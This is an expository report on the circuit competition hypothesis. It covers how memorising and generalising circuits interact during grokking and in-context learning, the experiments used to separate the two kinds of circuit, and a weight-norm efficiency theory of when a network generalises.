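# Circuit competition in neural network training, and how data and model size shape phase transitions

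## Background: circuits, sudden changes in training, and the two test cases

A neural network can often get its training examples right either by storing each answer separately or by computing the rule that produced them. Mechanisms of both kinds may form in the same network. According to the circuit competition hypothesis, they form at different speeds and share a limited resource, and some abrupt changes in training occur when one mechanism displaces another. The hypothesis was first developed in work on very small networks that do arithmetic. Researchers have since applied it to in-context learning, the ability to answer from examples given in the input.

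### Training a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. On a classification task, it takes an input and gives each possible answer a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss measures how bad the probabilities are. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. It is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows as the probability falls.

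Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly making small changes to the weights. In each update, called a step, the training program calculates whether to increase or decrease each weight to reduce the average loss on the training examples, then adjusts all the weights slightly. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch.

Training accuracy is the share of training examples on which the correct answer has the highest logit. Test accuracy, which many papers call "validation accuracy", is the same share on examples not used in training. The weights start at random values determined by the random seed, so researchers repeat a run with several seeds to see how much a result depends on the starting weights.

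One more ingredient matters a great deal here. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights, and the quantity it penalises is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the whole objective as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

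where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The two terms pull against each other. Once every training answer is right, the cross-entropy still falls if the logits grow, since larger logits mean more confident answers, and in a typical network the logits grow when the weights do. The penalty pushes the weights back down. So a network at 100% training accuracy has not necessarily stopped changing. Its weights can go on rearranging themselves for a long time while the training accuracy stays flat.

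### Circuits, and the parts of a transformer

The word "circuit" comes from research on image-recognition networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that the connections between neurons contain meaningful algorithms that can be read off with patience. In this report, a circuit is a part of a network's weights that carries out one identifiable computation from input to output. A memorising circuit gives the right answer only on training examples, while a generalising circuit computes the rule behind the examples and so gets unseen ones right too. Varma and colleagues refer to families of circuits, because many different settings of the weights can implement the same algorithm.

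Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, numbers or images, and keeps a vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which are plain blocks of neurons, transform each token's vector on its own. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into logits.

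The residual stream has a limited width. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues expected the stream's "bandwidth" to be in very high demand. This is one reason to doubt that two mechanisms in the same transformer are independent of each other.

Circuits also should not be equated with visible components, and the number of attention heads is a poor guide to the number of circuits. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on sequences with several independent hidden factors. The networks kept the factors in separate parts of the residual stream, but the attention circuits that updated them did not have to be separate, because the task constrained only the sum of the heads' contributions.

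### Modular addition and the first report of grokking

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. In this task, the network must add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 60 and 70, the sum is 130, so the answer is 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, so the complete task can be written as a table. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in the input indicates that 60 comes after 59.

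The task is useful because its table is finite. In the main experiment of *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), the researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on all the others. A network that only stored answers would get every training pair right but only about one in 113 of the rest, the same as guessing. A network that computes the sum gets both sets right. The trained networks do compute it, by a method that treats numbers as angles on a circle. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) relies on this contrast to use test accuracy as a stand-in for the generalising circuit, although there is a more direct way to detect that circuit.

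The stand-in is imperfect because addition is symmetric. A network that stored answers without regard to order would also get (70, 60) right after training on (60, 70). With 30% of the table in the training set, this would cover about 30% of the held-out pairs. A middling test score is therefore weaker evidence of a partly formed generalising circuit than it seems. Huang and colleagues dealt with the same symmetry when measuring how many random labels a network can store by giving both orders of a pair the same random label.

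Such tables became famous because of grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training set. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*. Their best-known curve comes from division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. Training accuracy was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy barely rose until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near one million. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, so at step 50,000 the run would have looked like hopeless overfitting.

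The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. Power and colleagues also trained networks on the table of products of permutations of five objects. When the training set was around 25–30% of that table, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to generalisation by 40–50%, while the time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves tended to rise together, and the delay shrank. On some tables, the networks never generalised within the allotted training time. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, they only memorised, even with 95% of the table to train on.

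Weight decay helped more than any other intervention they tried, and more than halved the data needed compared with most of the alternatives. Yet the famous million-step curve comes from a run without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks generalised after around 10,000 epochs across five seeds with weight decay, but saw no grokking in their setting without some form of regularisation. These two findings are in tension, and any account that gives weight decay the main role has to explain why grokking occurred in the million-step run without it.

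### A sequence task with two solutions

In the other test case, the model can answer through either in-context learning (ICL), which uses examples in the input without changing the weights, or in-weights learning (IWL), which uses associations stored in the weights during training.

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, built sequences that a network can solve in two ways. Each sequence has eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a final image, the query, whose label the network must predict. Three of the eight images are other drawings of the query character, and three more all show one distractor character. The network can find a matching character in the sequence and copy its label. Because each character keeps the same label throughout training, the network can also memorize which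 label belongs to which character. Both strategies give the right answer during training, so the training loss does not show which one the network is using.

Special test sequences can measure ICL and IWL separately. To measure ICL, Singh and colleagues show the model four images each of two characters and randomly relabel the characters 0 and 1 for every sequence. Stored labels no longer help, so the model can beat the 50% accuracy of guessing only by copying from the context. To measure IWL, they remove every image that matches the query from the context, so that only a stored label can help. Guessing among the 1,600 characters would be right once in 1,600 tries. In their runs, ICL appeared and later faded while the training loss kept falling. They caution that the line between the two is often blurry, since ICL can itself depend on information in the weights.

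The best-understood mechanism for ICL is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how this head works with another head in an earlier layer. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the earlier head copies into each token's vector the identity of the token before it, so the vector at "sat" also contains the information that "cat" came just before. At the final "cat", the induction head finds the position with that information and raises the logit of "sat" as the next word. The same operation works on random tokens, because it uses no stored table of which word follows which. In the task with handwritten characters, the analogous operation is to find an earlier drawing of the query's character and copy the label next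 to it.

Induction heads form abruptly. In the language models with more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues trained, they appeared between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text, and ICL improved sharply in the same window. The researchers measured ICL by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. That gap grew from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) before the window to about 0.4 after it. This notion of ICL is much broader than copying a label, so results about one may not carry over to the other. The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strong for small attention-only models, where removing the heads removes most of the effect, but largely correlational for big models. More recently, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that,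 on a minimal version of the task, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

### The competition idea in general form

In both test cases, two mechanisms each lower the training loss, draw on the same limited resource, and form at different speeds. Once the faster mechanism gives confident, correct answers on the training set, the loss is near zero and provides little gradient to build the slower one. Without another influence, the faster mechanism may stay. The slower mechanism can take over later only if something still favours it after the model has fitted the training set. In Varma and colleagues' account, the limited resource is parameter norm, and weight decay favours the slower, generalising circuit because that circuit produces larger logits with the same norm.

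Other versions emphasise speed. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, describe a race between memorisation and generalisation, based on the time a network needs for each. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) likewise describes a "kinetic competition" between subcircuits. These are different claims, and a result that supports one may not bear on another.

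The general form of the competition hypothesis allows either the more general or the less general mechanism to win. In grokking, a rule replaces stored answers, while in the image task, as Singh and colleagues point out, the direction is in a sense the opposite, because the more widely useful strategy gives way to stored labels. They offer competition between circuits as a possible cause, based on what they call initial evidence. A rise in one ability and a fall in another is not enough to show competition, and one would also want to see that hindering one mechanism helps the other.

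### "Phase transition", and along which axis

Researchers in this field call many of these changes phase transitions, usually in the loose sense that behaviour changes abruptly as training time, dataset size or model size changes. Olsson and colleagues use the term "phase change" and suggest that the comparison with melting ice is perhaps apt. Physicists use the term more strictly, for a non-smooth change in a bulk property when a control parameter such as temperature passes a critical value. This happens only in the limit of an infinitely large system. In a finite system the change is always a little rounded, so physicists check whether it sharpens in a predictable way as the system grows.

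A steep accuracy curve does not meet that standard. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that every curve from a finite training run is a finite-sample curve, and recommends reporting continuous quantities such as the loss and the weight norm alongside accuracy. Nanda and colleagues did something similar and found gradual change beneath the jump. A few researchers do use "phase transition" in the physical sense. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, applies a scaling analysis to the gradients and interprets grokking as self-organised criticality, a mechanism physicists have proposed for earthquakes. This claim is about gradients and needs its own evidence. Below, "phase transition" has the loose sense unless the physical one is specified.

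The meaning of a jump also depends on the horizontal axis. A curve against training time follows one network, while a curve against dataset size or model size compares many networks after training. A jump in the second kind of curve does not show whether any single run changed suddenly. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) varied several settings at once across 384 configurations of a small network on modular arithmetic. The main results divide up as follows.

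| Work | What varies |
|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | training time; share of the table used for training |
| Nanda and colleagues | training time |
| Varma and colleagues | dataset size |
| Huang and colleagues | dataset size and model size |
| Song and Ye | model size; the prime, which also sets dataset size |
| Kataria | dataset size, network width, learning rate, weight decay |
| Olsson and colleagues | training time, in models of several sizes |
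| Singh and colleagues | training time, repeated for several model and dataset sizes |
| *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* | number of distinct training tasks |

Dataset size has a much stronger effect than width. In Kataria's fit, the time until generalisation is proportional to dataset size to the power −2.04 and to width to the power −0.27, so doubling the data divides that time by about four, while doubling the width divides it by only about 1.2. The fit leaves roughly a quarter of the variation unexplained and improves when it includes interactions between the settings, so the exponents are best taken as averages over the tested range.

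Model size does affect a different quantity that Song and Ye measured, the delay between fitting the training set and generalising. In their small transformers, this delay was zero below a certain size, even in models with ample capacity to memorise, and became consistently positive only in larger ones. Width may therefore have little effect on when a model generalises but still determine whether it memorises first.

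## How two circuits are found inside one network

Researchers test whether a network contains two mechanisms, or one that slowly changes, by assigning parts of the network to each mechanism, removing those parts, and checking which answers go wrong. They have to do this because an accuracy curve cannot distinguish the two cases. Modular addition is the best place to start because its general solution leaves an easily recognised pattern in the weights.

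### The algorithm for modular addition

Nanda and colleagues reconstructed the algorithm of their one-layer transformer from its weights and activations (the values that its parts produce for a given input). The network treats addition as rotation. Pick a whole number $k$, called a frequency, and let the number $a$ stand for the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding 113 to $a$ then adds $k$ full turns, which leaves the position on the circle unchanged, just as it leaves the remainder unchanged. The computation runs as follows:

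1. The embedding, a table that gives each input number its vector, supplies the sine and cosine of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values and combine the products into the sine and cosine of the summed angle, $w_k(a+b)$. Its cosine, for example, is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines.
3. The output matrices give each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ and add up the scores for several frequencies.

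The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113, so the correct answer always scores highest. But a single frequency separates it poorly from some wrong answers. For 60 + 70, the correct answer is 17, and the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998 at frequency 14. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores leaves it far below the correct answer. The main network used five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) out of a possible 56. Networks trained from four other seeds used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies, mostly different ones.

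Periodic patterns in the weights could in principle be a by-product, so the researchers also tested how the output depends on them. They wrote the table of logits over all input pairs as a sum of waves and deleted some of the waves. Deleting everything outside the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, while deleting any one key frequency raised it considerably. When they removed the ten directions in the MLP output that carry the five sines and five cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network gets by giving all 113 answers the same probability. At the end of training, then, this circuit accounts for essentially all of the network's performance, and the rest of the output slightly raises the loss.

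### Following the circuit through training

Nanda and colleagues then applied the same deletions to checkpoints, the copies of the network saved during training. This gave them two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before an abrupt change in behaviour and are causally linked to it.

Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits. It is low once the generalising circuit works, whatever else the network contains. Excluded loss is the loss on the training set when only the key frequencies are removed. It is low as long as something other than the generalising circuit can produce the training answers. This measure relies on the assumption that stored answers are not concentrated at particular frequencies, so removing a few frequencies barely harms them.

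| Stage | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

All five seeds finished memorising by around 1,400 epochs, but the later stages came at different times.

During circuit formation, test accuracy stays flat even though the network's answers on training data depend more and more on the key frequencies. Accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, and each logit is the sum of both mechanisms' contributions. Both raise the right answer's logit on training pairs, but on unseen pairs the stored answers add more or less arbitrary scores, which can outweigh a correct but still weak signal. Nanda and colleagues found that keeping only the key frequencies improved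 accuracy during training, so the network could already generalise, in a sense, before the interference was gone. Test accuracy probably jumps because the signal is still growing while the interference shrinks.

Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay drives the changeover to the periodic, generalising circuit while the training loss is flat, since that circuit reaches the same training loss with smaller weights. The sum of squared weights falls throughout circuit formation and then drops more sharply during cleanup. In a run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the generalising circuit did not form.

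According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically derive progress measures of this kind from the completed mechanism and only then evaluate them at earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. A more important weakness for the competition hypothesis is that the measures identify only one circuit and treat whatever the key frequencies leave over as memorisation.

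A circuit can also shrink when no competing circuit is being removed. *MINAR* (2026) examined a network that had learned the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths in a graph. A generalising circuit appeared early and was much larger than the final one, but the extra parameters were necessary at that point. Training later reduced the circuit's size, though there was no second mechanism to remove.

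### A sparse subnetwork in the parity task

Researchers can also follow the neurons outside the generalising circuit in a task called sparse parity. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) used a version in which each input is a string of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them. The positions of these three values are the same in every string, but the network has to learn which they are. A network with one layer of 1,000 neurons fitted 1,000 training strings while its test accuracy stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. Much later, its test accuracy jumped to 100%.

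To find the neurons responsible, the researchers ranked them by the size of their incoming weights and removed those with the smallest weights first. They kept the smallest set that still gave the same prediction as the whole network on every input they checked. This set was large before the jump and shrank by orders of magnitude as the test loss fell. In five runs, it ended with six or eight neurons.

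These sizes fit a recognisable computation. A simple construction uses one neuron to detect each of the eight combinations of three ±1 values. Merrill and colleagues also found a construction with six neurons, and they speculate that their networks implement some variant of these two constructions. A four-neuron solution also exists, but training did not find it.

They then compared the average norm of this final subnetwork throughout training with that of all the other neurons and of a random group of the same size. The three averages were similar until slightly before the jump. Then the norm of the final subnetwork grew rapidly, while that of the other neurons slowly decayed. Neurons that had been active during memorisation grew a little before the jump and afterwards died out.

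Merrill and colleagues chose the subnetwork by the size of its weights at the end of training, so it was bound to have grown relative to the rest. The timing is more informative, because this selection did not require the growth to begin just before the jump. The subnetwork's predictions also came to match those of the whole network at the transition, and the remaining neurons' predictions matched them less well afterwards. The researchers call this competition and believe that the norm growth probably causes the switch. They did not slow the sparse subnetwork's growth to see whether the dense one would last longer.

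### A rule with exceptions

In ordinary grokking, both mechanisms give the right answer on every training example, so they are hard to tell apart from training performance. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, separated them by corrupting the data. They trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on half of the addition table modulo 97 and replaced 35% of the training labels with random ones. No rule produces those labels, so the network can fit them only by memorising them. Accuracy on the corrupted pairs is therefore, in effect, a test of memorisation, while accuracy on the held-out pairs shows whether the network has learned the rule.

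Without regularisation, the network reached nearly 100% on both. Doshi and colleagues call this outcome coexistence. To see which neurons did what, they used the fact that a neuron in the generalising solution has periodic weights. They split the weights $u$ of each neuron into frequency components $\tilde u$ and calculated the inverse participation ratio, a measure from physics:

$$\mathrm{IPR} = \left(\frac{\lVert \tilde u\rVert_4}{\lVert \tilde u\rVert_2}\right)^4 = \frac{\sum_j |\tilde u_j|^4}{\left(\sum_j |\tilde u_j|^2\right)^2}$$

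The ratio is 1/97 when all components are equally large and approaches 1 as one component dominates. In the coexistence networks, the neurons fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low ratios.

Pruning confirmed the division. When the researchers removed neurons one at a time from the low end, accuracy on the corrupted examples fell steadily, while accuracy on the held-out pairs and the correctly labelled training pairs stayed high. When they started from the high end, held-out accuracy fell, but the network still gave the same answers to the corrupted examples. This is stronger evidence for the memorising circuit than Nanda and colleagues had, because each group of neurons performs a function that the other cannot.

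Removing the periodic neurons also lowered accuracy on the correctly labelled training pairs, so the memorising neurons had evidently not stored all of those answers too. They mostly stored the mislabelled pairs, which looks more like a division of labour than a competition between two solutions to the same problem.

With enough weight decay, the network first fitted all the training labels, including the corrupted ones. Then its training accuracy dropped suddenly from 100% to about 65%, while test accuracy stayed at 100%, as it began giving the true sums for pairs with corrupted labels. This resembles the cleanup stage, except that here the loss of the stored answers is visible in the training accuracy. Networks trained with strong weight decay had almost no neurons with low ratios. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had a similar effect in this network. Batch normalisation,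 which rescales the neurons' outputs, left the memorising neurons in place but reduced their outputs. In one-layer transformers and deeper networks, only weight decay removed the memorised labels altogether.

### Is memorisation one circuit?

The evidence that a "memorising circuit" is a single mechanism is weak. *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a published discussion between the researchers Kaarel and Dmitry, treats memorisation as many tiny circuits, roughly one for each training example. On their account, storing one example takes about one adjustable direction in weight space, so training finds it quickly. A generalising circuit needs many weights to be coordinated before it is much use, but the same weights then serve every example. Each tiny memorising circuit may form abruptly, but thousands of these small jumps at different times add up to a smooth curve.

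The steady fall in accuracy when Doshi and colleagues pruned their memorising neurons fits this picture, but it would also fit one large store spread across many neurons. Telling the two apart would require checking whether pruning a given neuron always causes errors on the same few examples. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) offers some further support from a transformer. It replaced the activations of single attention heads, measured the effect on the answer, and found a "messy, scattered" arrangement at the memorisation stage.

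The network may not be purely memorising before it groks. Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer on modular addition and found that its test accuracy before grokking matched the share of held-out pairs it could answer by reversing a stored pair. On division, where order matters, early test accuracy was near zero. The network had apparently learned that addition is symmetric before it could compute sums. Grokking therefore probably replaces a mixture of stored answers and partial regularities. A network trained on random labels may be a poor stand-in for memorisation in experiments, because random labels contain no such regularities.

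The number of memorising circuits matters for the competition hypothesis. If there are thousands, each can shrink on its own as soon as it adds more to the weight-norm penalty than it takes off the loss. The generalising circuit would then have no single memorising circuit to displace.

### Separable parts and rival parts

Finding two groups of neurons with different functions does not show that one suppresses the other. If a network's last layer sums the neurons' contributions, any division of the neurons gives two subnetworks, as the formulas in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) show. Doshi and colleagues' networks without regularisation contained two working parts, and neither had eliminated the other by the end of training.

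Kaarel suggests that there may be no conflict, because in a network with far more weights than examples, the changes that store different examples point in nearly independent directions, so training can make all of them at once. Merrill and colleagues argue instead that surplus neurons make competition possible. The two views are compatible if the circuits compete for a scarce resource other than neurons, such as total weight norm. A network that needs only eight of its 1,000 neurons has plenty to spare, but weight decay penalizes total norm however many neurons there are.

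The two circuits do not always use separate neurons either. When Doshi and colleagues trained on clean labels with weight decay, most neurons had low ratios before grokking and high ratios after it. So the same neurons switched from one kind of solution to the other, whereas in the parity task one set died out and a different set grew. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports an even closer connection in models that had memorised wrong labels on reasoning problems. These models still computed the intermediate results of the general method and seemed to reuse them, in higher layers, to produce the memorised label. Removing the general mechanism from such a model might well damage its recall of the memorised labels too.

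Pruning a finished network shows what each circuit contributes at the end of training, but not how the circuits affected each other's growth, so it cannot establish whether they competed. A better test is to weaken the memorising circuit during training and measure how fast the generalising circuit then grows. If the two compete, the generalising circuit should grow faster than it would without the intervention, and suppressing it should make memorisation last longer. If its growth rate does not change, the two merely coexist, and if it grows more slowly, the memorising circuit was helping it.

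Such experiments need careful controls. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) confined training to 16 directions that the weights had followed in an earlier run, and none of 12 runs generalised. Confining it to 16 control directions also stopped grokking, so the first result was little evidence that the learned directions in particular mattered. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tested whether the simplification of weight matrices that accompanies grokking also causes it. It capped the complexity of a matrix throughout training, compared each cap with an uncapped control, and concluded that the simplification is more likely a sign of grokking than its cause.

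Some interventions combine different networks. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) gave a network the overall weight size of one run and the weight direction of another, then continued training. The final circuit resembled the one from the run that supplied the direction. A related technique swaps weights between checkpoints of a single run. Unlike pruning, both techniques can show what a later circuit inherits.

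The largest effect so far comes from an intervention on the generalising circuit. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) trained networks to combine permutations of five objects. They calculated beforehand which 16-dimensional part of the 120-dimensional embedding space a general solution needs. Without intervention, networks memorised the training set within 390 steps and generalised at a median of 64,050 steps. When the researchers confined the embeddings to that part of the space, the median fell to 150 steps. When they instead confined the embeddings to a part where some permutations are indistinguishable, the networks never generalised.

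In the runs without the intervention, the memorising part of the logits faded as the generalising part took over, as we would expect if the two circuits were competing. Jeong and colleagues instead interpret the delay as the time the network takes to find the right subspace. Their result shows that the generalising circuit can form almost at once when its embeddings start in the right place, but not whether the stored answers slow the search in an ordinary run, because the intervention changed where the search started without changing the stored answers.

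## Efficiency: how dataset size decides between memorising and generalising

Varma and colleagues argue that the number of training examples determines which circuit makes better use of the limited parameter norm. Their theory mainly describes the state in which training ends, and describes the path there more roughly. It makes unusually specific predictions, including the surprising one that a network that has learned modular addition should lose the rule again if training continues on too small a part of the addition table.

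### What efficiency means

Once a network answers every training example correctly, larger logits still lower the cross-entropy but require a larger parameter norm. Training can settle only where the drop in cross-entropy from increasing the logits further would be balanced by the rise in the norm penalty.

A circuit's efficiency is how large a logit it produces for a given parameter norm. To compare circuits, Varma and colleagues imagine scaling them all to produce the same average logit. $P_i$ is the parameter norm of circuit $i$ at that scale, so a lower $P_i$ means a more efficient circuit. They preferred $P_i$ to the ratio of logit to norm because the ratio can change as a circuit grows stronger, while $P_i$ does not.

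On this account, three conditions are enough for grokking:

1. The task has a generalising solution and a memorising solution, and both do well on the training set.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalising circuit forms more slowly.

Once the memorising circuit fits the training set and the generalising circuit has started to form, gradient descent can still lower the total loss by shifting norm from the inefficient circuit to the efficient one.

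### A simulation with two lookup tables

To check that these conditions suffice, Varma and colleagues built a model that contains almost nothing else. Each circuit is a fixed table. The generalising table gives a logit of 1 to the correct answer for every input and 0 to all other answers. The memorising table does the same on training inputs, but on each test input it gives its 1 to a wrong answer. The output is a weighted sum of the two:

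$$o^y(x) = w_G\,o_G^y(x) + w_M\,o_M^y(x)$$

Here $o^y(x)$ is the logit of answer $y$ for input $x$, and training adjusts only the weights $w_G$ and $w_M$. On a training input, the correct answer has logit $w_G + w_M$, so the cross-entropy depends only on this sum. On a test input, the correct answer has logit $w_G$ and one wrong answer has logit $w_M$, so accuracy depends on which weight is larger.

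The model also needs a way to make one circuit grow slowly. The researchers wrote each weight as a product of two subweights, $w_G = w_{G1}w_{G2}$ and $w_M = w_{M1}w_{M2}$, and trained the subweights by gradient descent. The gradient on one subweight is proportional to the other, so a product with small factors grows slowly at first and then speeds up. This method comes from Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris, who used it to represent a mechanism whose parts are of little use until all of them are present. The first subweight of each circuit starts at 0. The second starts at 1 for the memorising circuit and at 0.005 for the generalising one. A product's initial growth rate is proportional to the square of the second subweight's starting value, so the generalising weight initially grows 40,000 times more slowly.

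When all three conditions hold, the simulation produces the usual grokking curves. The memorising weight rises at once, while the generalising weight becomes noticeable only by about step 2,500. The test loss and the total norm both fall as the generalising weight replaces the memorising one.

The cross-entropy depends only on the sum of the memorising and generalising weights, so it pushes both up equally hard. When the memorising weight stops rising, the penalty on it balances this push. The penalty on the generalising weight is still close to zero, so the slow circuit keeps growing even after the training set has been fitted. As it grows, the answers become more confident and the push on both weights weakens, until the penalty on the memorising weight exceeds the push and that weight shrinks. Without weight decay, nothing in this model would reduce the memorising weight.

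Varma and colleagues then removed the conditions on efficiency and speed one at a time.

| Version | Norm of generalising circuit | Norm of memorising circuit | Starting value of the generalising circuit's second subweight | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions met | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | falls late |
| Generalising circuit less efficient | 4 | 2 | 0.005 | stays high |
| Equal speed | 1 | 2 | 1 | falls with the training loss |

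They did not simulate the absence of a generalising solution, but in that case nothing could bring the test loss down.

The simulation proves sufficiency in a very artificial setting. Its circuits have separate norms and interact only when their logits are added. Varma called this "completely unrealistic" in an interview with Filan (2024). He said that in trained networks, much of the norm before and after grokking is in the same weights, far more than expected by chance. He expected something closer to circuits cannibalising each other than to two fixed circuits being scaled up and down.

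### How the norm is divided

Whether the memorising circuit partly survives at the end of training or is entirely replaced by the efficient one depends on how much additional norm is needed to strengthen a circuit.

Suppose that doubling a circuit's weight doubles its norm, so that the penalty grows as the square of the weight. Suppose also that the memorising circuit needs twice the norm of the generalising one for the same logit. The penalty is then proportional to

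$$w_G^2 + 4w_M^2$$

If the total is fixed at $w_G + w_M = 1$, every division gives the same training answers with the same confidence. The penalty is 1 for the generalising circuit alone, 4 for the memorising circuit alone, and 1.25 for an even split. It is lowest when $w_G = 0.8$ and $w_M = 0.2$, at 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, which is less than for the generalising circuit alone. Because the penalty grows with the square of each weight, moving a little weight from the generalising circuit to an unused memorising circuit removes more penalty than it adds. The minimum is where the two marginal penalties, $2w_G$ and $8w_M$, are equal, so the generalising weight is four times the memorising weight.

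Varma and colleagues prove a general version. In a plain network of $\kappa$ layers with the common ReLU activation (which sets negative values to zero) and no bias terms, multiplying every parameter by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^\kappa$. They therefore assume that a circuit with weight $w_i$ has norm $w_i^{1/\kappa}P_i$. Under ordinary weight decay, and if all circuits give the same logits on the training set, the best weights for $\kappa$ below 2 satisfy

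$$w_i^* \propto P_i^{-\frac{2\kappa}{2-\kappa}}$$

With $\kappa = 1$ the exponent is −2, so norms of 1 and 2 give weights in the ratio 4 to 1, or 0.8 to 0.2, as found above. The simulation used $\kappa = 1.2$, which makes the exponent −3 and the ratio 8 to 1, or about 0.89 to 0.11. In the simulation's failed case, where the generalising circuit had a norm of 4 and the memorising circuit a norm of 2, the formula implies that the generalising circuit should still eventually receive one ninth of the weight, which is too little to change any answer.

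As $\kappa$ approaches 2, the less efficient circuit's share shrinks towards zero, and at 2 or above it is exactly zero. With $\kappa = 3$, for example, the penalty grows only as the two-thirds power of the weight, so the 0.8 to 0.2 division has a penalty of about 2.23, compared with 1 for the generalising circuit alone. Filan compared the two cases to investing, where it is better to spread money across options when returns diminish and to put it all into the best option when returns increase.

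The assumption about $\kappa$ has not held up well. In an online discussion, Varma or one of his colleagues wrote that they had expected norm and logits to follow such a power law in real networks, but that nearly all their evidence seemed to contradict it, though unnoticed confounders might explain this. So the theorem is best read as showing that both outcomes are possible, not as forecasting the exact shares in a trained transformer. Varma told Filan that the mixed case also predicts some memorisation even with plenty of data, which would leave a small gap between training and test performance. He said such a gap does exist but did not give its size.

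### The critical dataset size

So far the efficiencies have been assigned values. To explain why the generalising circuit should be more efficient, Varma and colleagues consider what happens when one example is added to the training set.

Adding an example to the training dataset cannot, on average, make the trained network more efficient. If the network trained on the larger dataset were more efficient, it would also have been the better solution to the old dataset, and training on the old dataset should have found it. If the old network already gets the new example right, as a generalising circuit does, nothing has to change and efficiency stays the same. A memorising circuit almost always gets the new example wrong, so the network needs extra norm to store the answer and becomes less efficient.

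The memorising circuit's norm $P_M$ therefore rises with the dataset size $D$, while the generalising circuit's norm $P_G$ stays constant. Storing a handful of answers is very easy, so the researchers assume that $P_M$ is smaller than $P_G$ for the smallest datasets. The two norms must then be equal at some critical dataset size, $D_{\text{crit}}$. The network should grok when trained on many more examples than that, but not on many fewer. On a task with few possible inputs, even the full set of examples may be smaller than $D_{\text{crit}}$.

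A rough calculation gives a feeling for what this implies. Suppose that every stored example adds the same amount to the memorising circuit's squared norm, which is a stronger assumption than Varma and colleagues make. Then $P_M^2/P_G^2 = D/D_{\text{crit}}$, and with $\kappa = 1$ the weights follow the same ratio:

$$\frac{w_G}{w_M} = \frac{D}{D_{\text{crit}}}$$

The 0.8 to 0.2 split would correspond to four times the critical number of examples. The weights change gradually with dataset size, but in the lookup-table model test accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% at $D_{\text{crit}}$, because every test answer is wrong while $w_M$ is the larger weight and right once $w_G$ is.

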